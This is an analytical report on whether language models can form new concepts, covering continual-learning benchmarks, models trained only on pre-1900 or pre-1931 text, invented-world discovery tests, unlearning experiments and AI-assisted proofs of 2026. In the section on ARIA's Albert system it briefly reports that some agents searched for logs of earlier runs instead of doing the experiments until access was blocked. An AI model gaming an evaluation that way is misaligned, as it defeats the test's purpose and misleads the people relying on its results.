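Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that longer context windows might go a long way towards continual learning. Byrnes responded with a test based on Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The datacenter is sealed for the equivalent of a century, with a virtual world for its inhabitants, and then opened to see what they have achieved. Human geniuses would have founded new sciences and schools of philosophy. Byrnes thinks that language models would not, however long their context windows, because their inventions would exist only in the text, not in the weights.

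The models could train on their own output. Byrnes would count that as real continual learning, but he doubts it would work in a closed system. Some of the output would be wrong, training on it would make the next model more confident in the mistakes, and the model after that would build on them. Whatever decides which ideas to keep needs some connection to the truth. Byrnes also worries that this kind of training would slowly wear away a model's good behaviour.

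In reply, one commenter suggested that a sufficiently reasonable model would catch its own mistakes, including systematic ones, and become more reasonable with each round. Both outcomes are possible in a simple model. Suppose each round adds errors equal to 2% of what the system believes, and the system then catches a share $c$ of all the errors present. The errors eventually level off at

$$\frac{0.02\,(1-c)}{c}.$$

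If the system catches half of the mistakes each time, they settle at 2%. If it catches only one in twenty, they reach 38%, and if it catches none, they keep growing. In formal mathematics, proof checkers make $c$ close to 1. Byrnes points out that people made progress in mathematics long before they had proof checkers, so human judgement must also catch many mistakes. For a mistake that every copy of a model shares, $c$ could be close to zero.

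Developers keep training new models, though. Suppose a model has a context window of a million tokens, leaves half of it free for work, and writes 1,000 tokens of notes after each of ten tasks a day. It has room for 50 days of notes. By then its developers may be close to releasing a new model, which they can train on papers and documents written in the meantime. Each release could then add a level or two of concepts built on earlier ones, even if Byrnes is right about fixed weights. Faster ways to update a model may also be coming. In February 2026, Sakana AI presented a system in which one network reads a document and immediately generates a small set of extra weights for another. Byrnes did not consider this real continual learning, by which he means the ability to acquire new ways of thinking as well as new information.

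People still contribute a lot to this process. METR describes how Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He left the mathematical choices to the model. But METR notes that generic prompts like this can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer. In the sealed box, the models would have to do all of that themselves.

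AI research might not require many layers of new concepts, each built on the last. The commenter who defended notes argued that machine learning, statistics and computer science already have well-developed concepts, and that plenty of improvements can still be found with them. If so, a model could automate most of the work without learning any new concepts on the job. This is plausible for making AI more capable, where experiments can show whether an idea works. For alignment, it depends on whether the field needs conceptual breakthroughs, as the fourth premise of the sceptic's argument claims.

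### What agents carry over from one task to the next

If Byrnes is right, agents with fixed weights should be bad at building on experience. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) likewise reports that current agents cannot reliably improve over long deployments. Recent benchmarks measure how well agents learn from experience, but most test things much easier to learn than a new field.

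Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, gave agents series of related problems with a hidden structure to discover. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure column names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. If it works this out early, it needs fewer queries later. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent has learned stops being true. The researchers ran each system with and without memory of the earlier problems and calculated how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

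$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r_{\text{memory}} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}.$$

A system that averages 0.2 out of 1 when it starts fresh and 0.4 with memory has a gain of 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its entire history in the context window, achieved 25.4%. The same model achieved only 18.2% when it had to keep its own notes. A more elaborate memory system, running on GPT-5.4, achieved 8.6% at twice the cost of the best system. Agents often kept a mistaken early belief even when feedback contradicted it. These results are discouraging for the idea that models will write themselves good explanations, though they don't rule out that training could teach them to.

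The tasks in Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, are closer to research. Five agents worked through series of three to five related machine learning problems, with half an hour for each. A quarter of the way into a problem, agents that remembered earlier problems led agents starting fresh by 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Memory mostly helped agents produce a first working solution sooner, or a better first solution, but didn't generally help them improve on it. The two agents that did best without memory, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, had slightly lower final scores on average with it.

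Qin and colleagues also tested the effect of notes alone. They started a fresh agent for each problem and gave it only written lessons from earlier problems. Compared with lessons from an unrelated series, relevant lessons improved the first solution for three of four models. But those three models then took longer to find good solutions, and relevant lessons either made little difference to the final results or made them worse. Most of the study's comparisons rest on a single pair of runs, so the small differences may be due to chance.

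*CL-bench*, a different benchmark with a similar name, is the closest to Byrnes's textbook test. Experts wrote texts containing knowledge that models could not have seen in training, such as fictional legal systems and invented game rules (according to Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page). *CL-bench* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of a sample of the tasks without the texts. With the texts it solved 23.7%, the best result of ten models, according to HyperAI. So a model can learn a fair amount from its context window and still fail most of the time. Missing information doesn't seem to be the reason, since *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to the task or the text.

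Other studies are more encouraging about notes. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that agents with fixed weights could learn from feedback in ordinary work, and that the lessons they stored also helped other models. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that an instruction learned from one kind of code repair could do harm in another. Retrieving instructions only for the kind of task they came from raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816.

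Updating the weights is not yet a dependable alternative. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* tested whether systems could absorb recent news, software changes and facts about a user's life. It found systematic failures both in methods that look up new information and in methods that train on it. This is compatible with Byrnes's view, because he argues that changing the weights is necessary, not that every method of changing them works.

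The benchmarks support his observation that models are poor at continual learning, but they provide little evidence for or against his explanation. Clinging to a wrong belief and applying an old lesson too widely are failures of judgement that people also make, and they can happen in a subject with no new concepts. A fictional legal system is also built from familiar ideas such as contracts and penalties. Many of the models tested are several releases old, and low scores from a particular year are not enough to support a claim about what fixed weights can never do.

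### Whether long proofs count against the argument

The AI proofs of 2026 look like good evidence against Byrnes, because a model working on a hard problem has to build on its own earlier results. A proof may define a new kind of object on page 3, prove some facts about it, and use them on page 30. The definition is in the context window, not the weights. If a model can do this reliably, fixed weights do not prevent it from using what it has just defined, and the strongest reading of the fourth step in Byrnes's argument is wrong.

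A long proof doesn't have to be a tall one, however. Give every concept that appears in the training text a height of 0, and every new concept $c$ the height

$$h(c) = 1 + \max_{d}\, h(d),$$

where $d$ ranges over the concepts needed to define $c$. A proof with 10,000 steps might never go above a height of 2 or 3, if it mostly applies known methods to objects that it defines in familiar terms. For a model that had never seen the subject, linear algebra would be much taller, and its concepts also depend on one another in many directions. Byrnes's argument allows for proofs of any length so long as they stay low. When he wrote, before the autumn's results, he understood mathematicians to agree that language models had not yet come up with useful new conceptual frames.

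Height is an imperfect measure because a model can sometimes avoid a tall concept by replacing it with its definition, as a proof checker does. The checker also flags misused terms, so a model can correct its mistakes without understanding the terms very well. Measuring the height of the 2026 proofs would still test Byrnes's argument more fairly than counting their pages. The linear algebra experiment would be an even better test, and researchers have come closest to running it by training models only on text from before a chosen date.

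## Tests with models that have never seen the discovery

Researchers can directly test whether a language model can make a conceptual breakthrough by keeping a past discovery out of its training data and seeing whether the model makes it anyway. The most popular test case is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argued that no current language model could have invented the theory.

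### Why general relativity is a hard case

Zahavy borrows a distinction from the philosopher Charles Peirce, who sorted inferences by how they connect a rule, a case and a result:

- **Deduction** goes from a rule and a case to a result. Given Newton's law of gravity and the planets' positions today, an astronomer can calculate where Mars will be next year.
- **Induction** goes from cases and results to a rule. A comet has come back about every 76 years, so it probably always will.
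- **Abduction** starts with a surprising result and guesses at something that would explain it. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune close to where he had predicted. He later explained a small drift in Mercury's orbit the same way, by a planet called Vulcan, which does not exist.

Le Verrier kept Newton's rule and guessed at a new case. Abduction can also produce a new rule, which Zahavy thinks language models cannot do. He thinks they have mastered induction and are rapidly getting good at deduction.

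When Einstein started on gravity in 1907, Newton's theory was in no trouble. Mercury's drift was the only known anomaly, and Vulcan was supposed to take care of it. But there was a coincidence that nobody had explained. A body's inertial mass $m_i$ is its resistance to being accelerated, and its gravitational mass $m_g$ determines how strongly gravity pulls on it, so in a gravitational field of strength $g$ it accelerates at

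$$a = \frac{m_g}{m_i}\,g.$$

Everything falls at the same rate only if the two masses are equal, and experiments had confirmed that they were, to about one part in a billion. Newton's theory allows this but doesn't explain it. Einstein realised that a person falling off a roof would feel no gravity, and that a physicist in a box accelerating through empty space would see dropped objects fall just as they do on Earth. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same, which explains why the masses are equal.

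Einstein did not turn this into a theory until 1915. He and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close in 1913, but wrongly concluded that their equations did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak, and lost two years. The measurement of starlight bending around the Sun, which made the theory famous, came years after the theory.

Zahavy infers that a system trained to reduce its prediction errors would not have found general relativity, because there was almost no error to reduce. Even if Mercury's orbit had registered as an error, adding the hypothetical planet Vulcan would have been a simpler fix than rebuilding space and time. He accepts that a modern model, given Einstein's principles, could plausibly derive the rest, and could even have caught Einstein's 1913 mistake. But he calls language models "structurally incapable" of arriving at the principles, because Einstein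 reached them by imagining what falling feels like and a language model has only text.

### Whether the limit is structural

The lack of an error signal is as much a puzzle about Einstein as about AI, since he had the same data as other physicists. He differed from them in disliking unexplained coincidences, and in disliking having one kind of physics for fields and another for forces acting at a distance. He had acquired those tastes before he began work on general relativity. A model could presumably acquire similar ones from human writing or from rewards, without any training signal that points to that theory in particular.

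Zahavy himself says that an AI could plausibly flag the conflict between Maxwell's equations and Newton's absolute time, much as it would flag a bug in code, though he doubts it could find the fix. *The Coherence Principle* (2026) suggests scoring a theory by how well it fits the structure of theories that experiments have already confirmed, which might help with the fix. In 1915, with special relativity among the confirmed theories, this score would have favoured general relativity over Newton's theory, although the same score calculated from the physics of 1900 would have strongly disfavoured general relativity. This is a reconstruction with hindsight, and the score can only rank theories that somebody has already thought of, but it does mean that a search for new theories need not depend on errors in the data.

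The argument about physical sensation is also weaker than it looks. Einstein had never accelerated through empty space in a box. He put the thought experiment into words, and text from before 1907 often describes people falling, riding in lifts and being thrown about in carriages. Zahavy offers no experiment showing that reading about falling isn't enough, though it may be a poor substitute for having a body. He also accepts that the ARC puzzles, where the solver infers a hidden rule from two to five examples, require an abductive leap, and OpenAI's o3 solved most of the original set in December 2024.

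Zahavy's proposed remedy is to connect models to simulated worlds in which they can act, such as those generated by Google's Genie. If that would work, the obstacle is what developers train models on, which they can change. But he also says his proposal is tailored to the physical sciences. Nobody has a bodily sense of a misspecified objective, so any breakthroughs in alignment must come from something other than physical intuition.

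None of this shows that a language model can make the jump. Zahavy may be right about current models even if his explanation is wrong, and we can find out by testing them.

### Keeping the answer out of the training text

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described such a test at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to a Science and Technology Daily article by 张 (2026), *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*. Developers would train a language model only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it rediscovered general relativity. In this report, a historical-cutoff model is a language model trained only on text from before a chosen date. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) points out that the results could also be evidence about physics. AI may not have found the next general relativity because no simple, testable revolutions remain. That explanation would become more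 likely if models could rediscover old theories but still found no new ones.

Telling a modern model to forget everything after 1911 would be much cheaper, but *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge. Another option is to disguise the problem. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, restated landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical vocabulary.

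In a small experiment, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested how much a model's judgement of scientific explanations depends on familiar names. A 20-billion-parameter model saw pairs of rival explanations and had to say which one reinterpreted the existing concepts. One pair set Dan Shechtman's quasicrystals against Linus Pauling's claim that they were ordinary crystals grown together. The model was right 87% of the time with the original names and 48% of the time when every name was replaced with an arbitrary one, where guessing would give 50%. The exception was relativity, where it scored 100% with either set of names because it could recognise the expression $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}$ even with different letters.

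Memory of history can't fully explain the drop in accuracy. Two of the five pairs were invented for the experiment, so the model could not have remembered them, yet its accuracy on those also fell, from 83% to 25%. Disguising the names also hides what each quantity is, and a physicist who didn't know which symbol stood for mass might do badly too. A disguise good enough to prevent recall may therefore make the problem harder than the one the original discoverer faced.

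### A model from before 1900

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model called Machina Mirabilis on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. He then gave it four physics problems based on the kinds of observations that led to quantum mechanics and relativity, and had a modern model judge its answers.

One problem concerned the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. According to 张, the model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta that Einstein proposed in 1905. But the model mostly failed, producing plausible-sounding physics in the style of its period without seeming to understand how the phenomena were related. Hla himself had doubts about how much the better answers showed.

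He was right to be careful. Newton had described light as a stream of particles, and a model trained on books from before 1900 would have read about that at length. Einstein's proposal was more specific. Each quantum has an energy proportional to the light's frequency $\nu$, so an electron that needs energy $\phi$ to escape the metal leaves with at most

$$E_{\max} = h\nu - \phi.$$

That explains why dim violet light can free electrons from a metal when bright red light can't. The phrase "independent pulses" doesn't explain this. A judge that knows quantum mechanics may also be too generous, since it can read the idea of a photon into a sentence that a reader in 1899 would have taken as Newton's particle theory of light.

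Another prompt described Einstein's accelerating box. According to Zahavy, Einstein's jump was thinking of the box. Hla's model was given the box and only had to say what follows from it, which is much easier, but it still rarely succeeded.

Machina Mirabilis is also a very weak model. Training it took about $4 \times 10^{20}$ operations, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 700 times as many, and nobody expected GPT-3 to do original physics. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares how well several models predict text from before their own cutoffs. Hla's base model needed 1.46 bits per byte (lower is better), while Llama 3.1 8B, a small modern model, needed 0.86. The comparison is rough because the texts come from different periods.

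### A larger model from 1930

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a more serious attempt at the same thing. They trained talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. They chose that date because earlier works are out of copyright in the United States. Talkie's training data covers general relativity, so it can't be used for Hassabis's test, but they suggest later targets, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter, xerography and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers.

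They first tried something more modest, testing whether models whose training data never mentioned digital computers could learn to program one. They gave the models a few short Python programs as examples and 100 attempts at each new problem. These models did far worse than models trained on the web, and every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. Given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, one model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that it understood inverse functions, and they report slow but steady improvement as the models get larger.

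Talkie also shows how hard it is to keep later information out of the training text. Its makers filtered the text for anachronisms, but an earlier, smaller version could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues mention that such facts can get in through wrong dates on modern documents and through later introductions or footnotes in old ones. A scientific discovery could get in the same way. For example, a model meant to be trained only on text up to 1900 might learn about relativity from one editor's footnote to a reprint of Maxwell.

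Scanning errors also make old text poor training material. For the same amount of computation, models trained on ordinary machine scans of historical text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer scanning software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts.

Talkie's makers turned it into a chatbot by using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold practice conversations with it. They admit that this shapes its behaviour anachronistically, and the smaller version spoke in listicles after the training. The training rewarded talkie for following instructions, not for solving scientific problems, so it also lacks most of what reinforcement learning has added to modern models. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text,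 enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That would be a big improvement, but such a model would still be several years behind the systems that solved open problems in 2026.

### Worlds with invented laws

If it is too difficult to keep later discoveries out of a model's training data, researchers can test models in an invented world instead. Nobody has written down the answer there, so a modern model can use all its abilities.

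Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) ran such a test with a system called Albert. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes how Albert works in five simulated worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference. Each has about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth. One copy of a language model proposes hypotheses, another chooses which to test, and a third runs the experiment with simulated instruments. This continues for up to 24 hours, and then Albert submits a theory.

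GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Gemini found every relationship in the causal world, and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of five in ecology, physics or genetics. ARIA scores generously, counting the best of three runs and not penalising false rules. But scores rose steeply over the six months before June 2026, so the remaining failures may not last. Early on, some agents looked for logs of previous runs instead of doing the experiments, and ARIA had to block their access.

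The results are strong evidence against the view that models can only find rules they have already read, but weaker evidence that models can form new concepts. ARIA keeps the rules secret so that they don't end up in training data, which means outsiders can't judge whether finding them takes a new concept or just an unusual combination of familiar ones. For example, a rule that heavier objects fall more slowly would contradict what models have read about gravity but would involve only familiar concepts.

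*SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model's existing knowledge hinders discovery. It uses pairs of environments, one with a real scientific law and one with an altered version. Five leading models did worse when the law didn't match what they knew. Choosing their own experiments helped the strongest models and harmed weaker ones when the number of experiments was limited. All five struggled to work out exact laws in unfamiliar settings. Human scientists also cling to what they know, as the story of Vulcan shows, so it would be useful to test physicists in the same environments.

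### The model that learned orbits and missed gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, come closer to testing whether prediction alone leads to a new concept. They simulated many solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict where the planets would go next. It became very good at this, even for solar systems it had not been trained on. In this it resembled Johannes Kepler, who described the planets' orbits precisely before anyone knew why they had that shape.

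The researchers tested whether the network had also learned Newton's law of gravity. A network's predictions after training on very little data reveal its "inductive bias", the kind of pattern it tends to fit. So they trained it further on a few examples of the force on a planet. If it had already been using something like Newton's law, it should have predicted the other forces correctly, but its predictions were badly wrong. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched them, they found a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each batch of solar systems.

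They saw something similar with the board game Othello. A network trained on lists of moves tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. It had kept track of little more than what it needed to predict the next move.

This supports Zahavy, who cites it, but it doesn't show that prediction can never lead to a law. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every planet moved in a simple ellipse and Kepler's knowledge was enough for nearly perfect predictions. The network had no text, no algebra and no reward for finding one law that covered every case. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) explains the failure by arguing that inductive biases guide which model of the world a transformer learns. If so, this is a failure of one training setup, and different training choices could produce a different result.

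*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) has agents experiment on simulated particles under a hidden force law. It scores their predictions and explanations separately, because a system can predict almost perfectly and still have the wrong theory.

### Making a modern model forget

A third approach starts from a capable modern model and removes one discovery from it. Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposed doing this with a theorem $T$. Developers would make the model unlearn $T$ together with its "forget-closure" $\mathcal{F}(T)$, which includes paraphrases, supporting lemmas and any chain of facts that leads to $T$. They would then give the model some axioms and use a proof checker to test whether it could prove $T$ again.

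Yang reported no experiment, and the forget-closure is hard to define. The axioms themselves lead to $T$, so someone has to decide which intermediate steps amount to already knowing it. If they remove too little, the model only has to fill in a gap, but if they remove too much, it has to redo a century of mathematics. Unlearning is also unreliable, because a little further training can often restore what a model seemed to have forgotten.

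Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, carried out a version of the idea with 20 classic algorithms from computer science. They rewarded models of 4 to 12 billion parameters for fluent answers that revealed nothing about the target algorithm. Then they set programming problems with time limits strict enough to require it or something equally fast. The models could run code and got feedback on failed attempts. With no hints, none of the three models ever recovered nine of the 20 algorithms in 128 trials each. Results for one of them, Gemma-4-12B, show the range:

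| Algorithm | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadane (largest sum in a list) | 98.4% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Dijkstra (shortest paths) | 88.3% | 95.3% | 100.0% |
| Prim (cheapest connecting network) | 3.1% | 0.0% | 93.8% |
| Knuth–Morris–Pratt (text search) | 0.0% | 3.1% | 85.9% |
| Strassen (matrix multiplication) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

The models mostly recovered the simple algorithms and failed on those with a less obvious central idea, such as Strassen's, which multiplies matrices with fewer multiplications than people had thought necessary. With feedback, the models kept trying for longer but didn't recover any more algorithms.

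These figures may understate what the models could invent. Zhao and colleagues treat them as an approximate upper limit, since any knowledge that survived the unlearning could only help, but the training also punished the models for talking about the algorithm and may have taught them to avoid ideas they could otherwise have reached. The figures for Prim's algorithm look suspicious for this reason. Prim's differs from Dijkstra's by only one line, yet Gemma recovered Dijkstra's 88% of the time and Prim's 3%. The models succeeded when given step-by-step hints, which shows that they could still write the code, but not that they could think of the algorithm as easily as a model that had never encountered it.

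### What a failure can show

So far, models have mostly failed to rediscover the larger ideas. How much this should change anyone's mind depends on how likely they were to succeed in the first place. Suppose someone thinks it is 50% likely that imitation can lead to conceptual breakthroughs. Suppose also that if it can, a model the size of Hla's would have a 1% chance of showing it on a given test, and that if it can't, the model is certain to fail. After a failure, the probability should become

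$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.99}{0.5 \times 0.99 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.497.$$

A small model's failure hardly changes the estimate. If a much stronger model with an 80% chance of passing failed the same test, the estimate would fall to about 17%. We can still learn something from small models by comparing results across sizes. Steady improvement on Hla's problems from one billion parameters to ten billion and then to a hundred billion would be informative even if none of the answers were right.

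General relativity is also an odd choice of test, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed it. A model that fails might still be able to do what a good physicist does. A fairer test would use a range of discoveries, including some that several people made independently, since those were presumably within reach at the time.

The prompts should contain the observations people had at the time, including the misleading ones, without singling out those that turned out to matter. The model should be able to request any experiment that was possible then and get the result. The researchers should publish how many answers the model gave and how many were wrong. To test the judge, they could mix in answers that describe rejected theories, such as the existence of the planet Vulcan, and check that it doesn't reward those too. They should also give the same problems to a modern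 model of the same size, trained on text that includes the answer. If that model can't explain general relativity properly, there is no point in testing whether the historical model can come up with it.

For alignment, a cutoff of 2018 would be more useful than one of 1911. Far more text survives from before the later date, and most of it was digital from the start, so it would have fewer scanning errors and doubtful dates. A model trained only on that text would not have seen debate or mesa-optimisation. Researchers could describe the problem that debate is meant to solve and see whether the model came up with the method. Training such a model at the scale of today's best models would be very expensive, and few customers would want an assistant whose knowledge ends in 2017.

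## Open problems that AI solved in 2026, and how new the ideas were

Open problems avoid the main weakness of these historical tests. Researchers don't have to remove the answer from the training data, because nobody has written it down yet, so they can use the strongest models they have. In mathematics and theoretical computer science, they can also be nearly certain whether an answer is right, especially if someone writes the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

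The first proof of an open problem may use only known ideas. Whether the results of 2026 count against the premise that an imitator can only recombine existing ideas depends on which idea made each proof work and where it came from.

### Points at distance one

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with spacing 1 gives almost $2n$ pairs, but there is a trick that does better. Because $25 = 5^2 + 0^2 = 3^2 + 4^2$, most points in a large grid have 12 others at a distance of exactly 5. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns those into unit distances and gives almost $6n$ pairs. Other distances do better still, and Erdős thought that no arrangement could beat grids of this kind by much. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics*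 (2026) gives his proposed limit as

$$n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$$

for some constant $C$, so the exponent creeps down towards 1 as $n$ grows.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found arrangements with more pairs than that, which disproved the conjecture. Most mathematicians had believed it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. The model used tools from algebraic number theory, which studies number systems larger than the whole numbers, such as the numbers $a + bi$. Erdős's grids already use these numbers a little, since $a^2 + b^2 = (a+bi)(a-bi)$, but nobody had successfully applied the field's more advanced tools to the problem.

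Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation" if a human had submitted it. Jacob Tsimerman called the construction intimidating. Arul Shankar, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, made the strongest claim, that current models are "capable of having original ingenious ideas". Shankar's remark appeared in OpenAI's announcement, and Tsimerman has since taken a job at OpenAI, but Gowers and the other mathematicians who wrote a companion paper had checked the proof in detail. They also published a streamlined version, and within weeks people had substantially improved the result.

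This is a clear case of grade 2, a known tool applied to a problem where nobody had made it work. Gowers later made much the same point. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, he observed that the model relied on "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but that no human deserved credit for the solution.

Four other mathematicians soon applied techniques related to the model's to the "sum-product" conjecture, also from Erdős. The conjecture is that a large set of numbers can't have both few different pairwise sums and few different pairwise products. For example, {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} has 9 sums and 14 products, while {1, 2, 4, 8, 16} has 15 sums and 9 products. The mathematicians found sets of real numbers for which both counts grow more slowly than expected. The version for whole numbers is still open.

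### More zeros on the line

The Riemann zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It equals zero at infinitely many complex numbers. The Riemann hypothesis is the 1859 conjecture that all the zeros that matter for the primes have a real part of exactly 1/2, so they lie on one vertical line. By the summer of 2026, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros are on the line.

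In August an unreleased version of Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes the process. The project started when Jarred Sumner asked Claude to make a serious attempt at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. Two copies developed the key ideas, 13 contributed suggestions, and 30 tried to develop new ideas and failed. Most of the others checked the arguments. Sumner's messages were mostly encouragement, such as "believe in yourself".

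The proof combines two existing lines of work. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery introduced a way to study how the zeros are spaced, but it required assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh had recently shown how to do without that assumption. Claude joined their results to a quadratic form used in a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. A quadratic form here is a rule that assigns a number to every function in some collection. This one is positive in the directions given by zeros on the line and negative in those given by zeros off it, so showing that there are many positive directions shows that many zeros are on the line.

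A simple inequality illustrates how this can work. If the form has strengths $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ in its independent directions, and they add up to more than zero, then

$$\text{number of positive } \lambda_i \;\ge\; \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

For strengths of 3, 2, 1 and −1, the right-hand side is 25/15, or about 1.7, so at least two of the strengths must be positive. This bound requires only two totals, and number theorists already knew how to calculate such totals from the primes.

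Anthropic says the new step was to treat the positive and negative directions together in a single space, and that this took "courage". That suggests mathematicians already had the concepts they needed.

James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said in Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide". When mathematicians talk about a new idea, they can mean a new way of combining known things, and Anthropic's account of the proof fits that description. Maynard's remark therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Claude invented a concept. Grade 2 seems fair because Claude successfully used a tool from one line of research in another, although the two lines were closely related and a strict marker might give it grade 1.

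Andrew Sutherland of MIT was more impressed that Claude had given up on the question it was asked and made progress on a different one. He thought the result showed that AI could do interesting research "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it". The second question was decades old, though, and already had a record to beat.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 6 October OpenAI released 377 results. One of them proved the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. It says that the real parts of the zeros all stay below some fixed number less than 1, but not that they all equal 1/2. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that the vast majority of the consequences of the full hypothesis follow from the weaker one.

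Mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need new concepts, but this one didn't. It uses techniques from Alexander Dunn and Radziwiłł, and Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", so it is grade 1 or 2 despite its importance. People who know a field extremely well can therefore be wrong about whether it needs a conceptual breakthrough. This is a reason for caution about defending the fourth premise of the sceptic's argument on the grounds that alignment feels as if it needs new concepts.

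On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, along with a generalised version of it. Their argument descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov invented in 1969 for an easier relative of the hypothesis, which concerns equations over finite number systems. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial that vanishes at every solution several times over. A non-zero polynomial of degree $D$ has at most $D$ roots, counting repeats. So if it vanishes $M$ times at each of $N$ solutions,

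$$N M \le D, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad N \le \frac{D}{M}.$$

If a polynomial of degree 1,000 vanishes ten times at each solution, there are at most 100 solutions. If it vanished only once at each, the bound would be 1,000.

Mathematicians check for repeated roots by taking derivatives, but whole numbers don't have derivatives, so it is hard to find anything like a repeated root when the problem is about ordinary primes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude got round this. Alpöge was combining two ideas, one of them already new, in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude towards the matching situation in the real problem. There they used "theta lifts", a standard operation that turns one highly symmetrical function into another, and treated each lift as the equivalent of a repeated root. Claude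 suggested chaining together about $\sqrt{X}$ lifts for a sum over the primes up to $X$, or about 1,000 lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge described this as one of dozens of moments that left him in awe, and said that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

The proof is undoubtedly correct. Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files passed every machine check, including one by an independently written checker. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a shorter version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed machine checking.

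The proof is hard to understand. The mathematician Terence Tao gave his first impression in a blog post, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He wrote that the proof seems to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a large body of theory that links number theory to symmetry, and he expected that digesting it would take some time. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person". Rubinstein has been writing a readable guide with help from three AI systems, and the guide had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It derives the hypothesis from thirteen intermediate statements but doesn't prove any of them outright.

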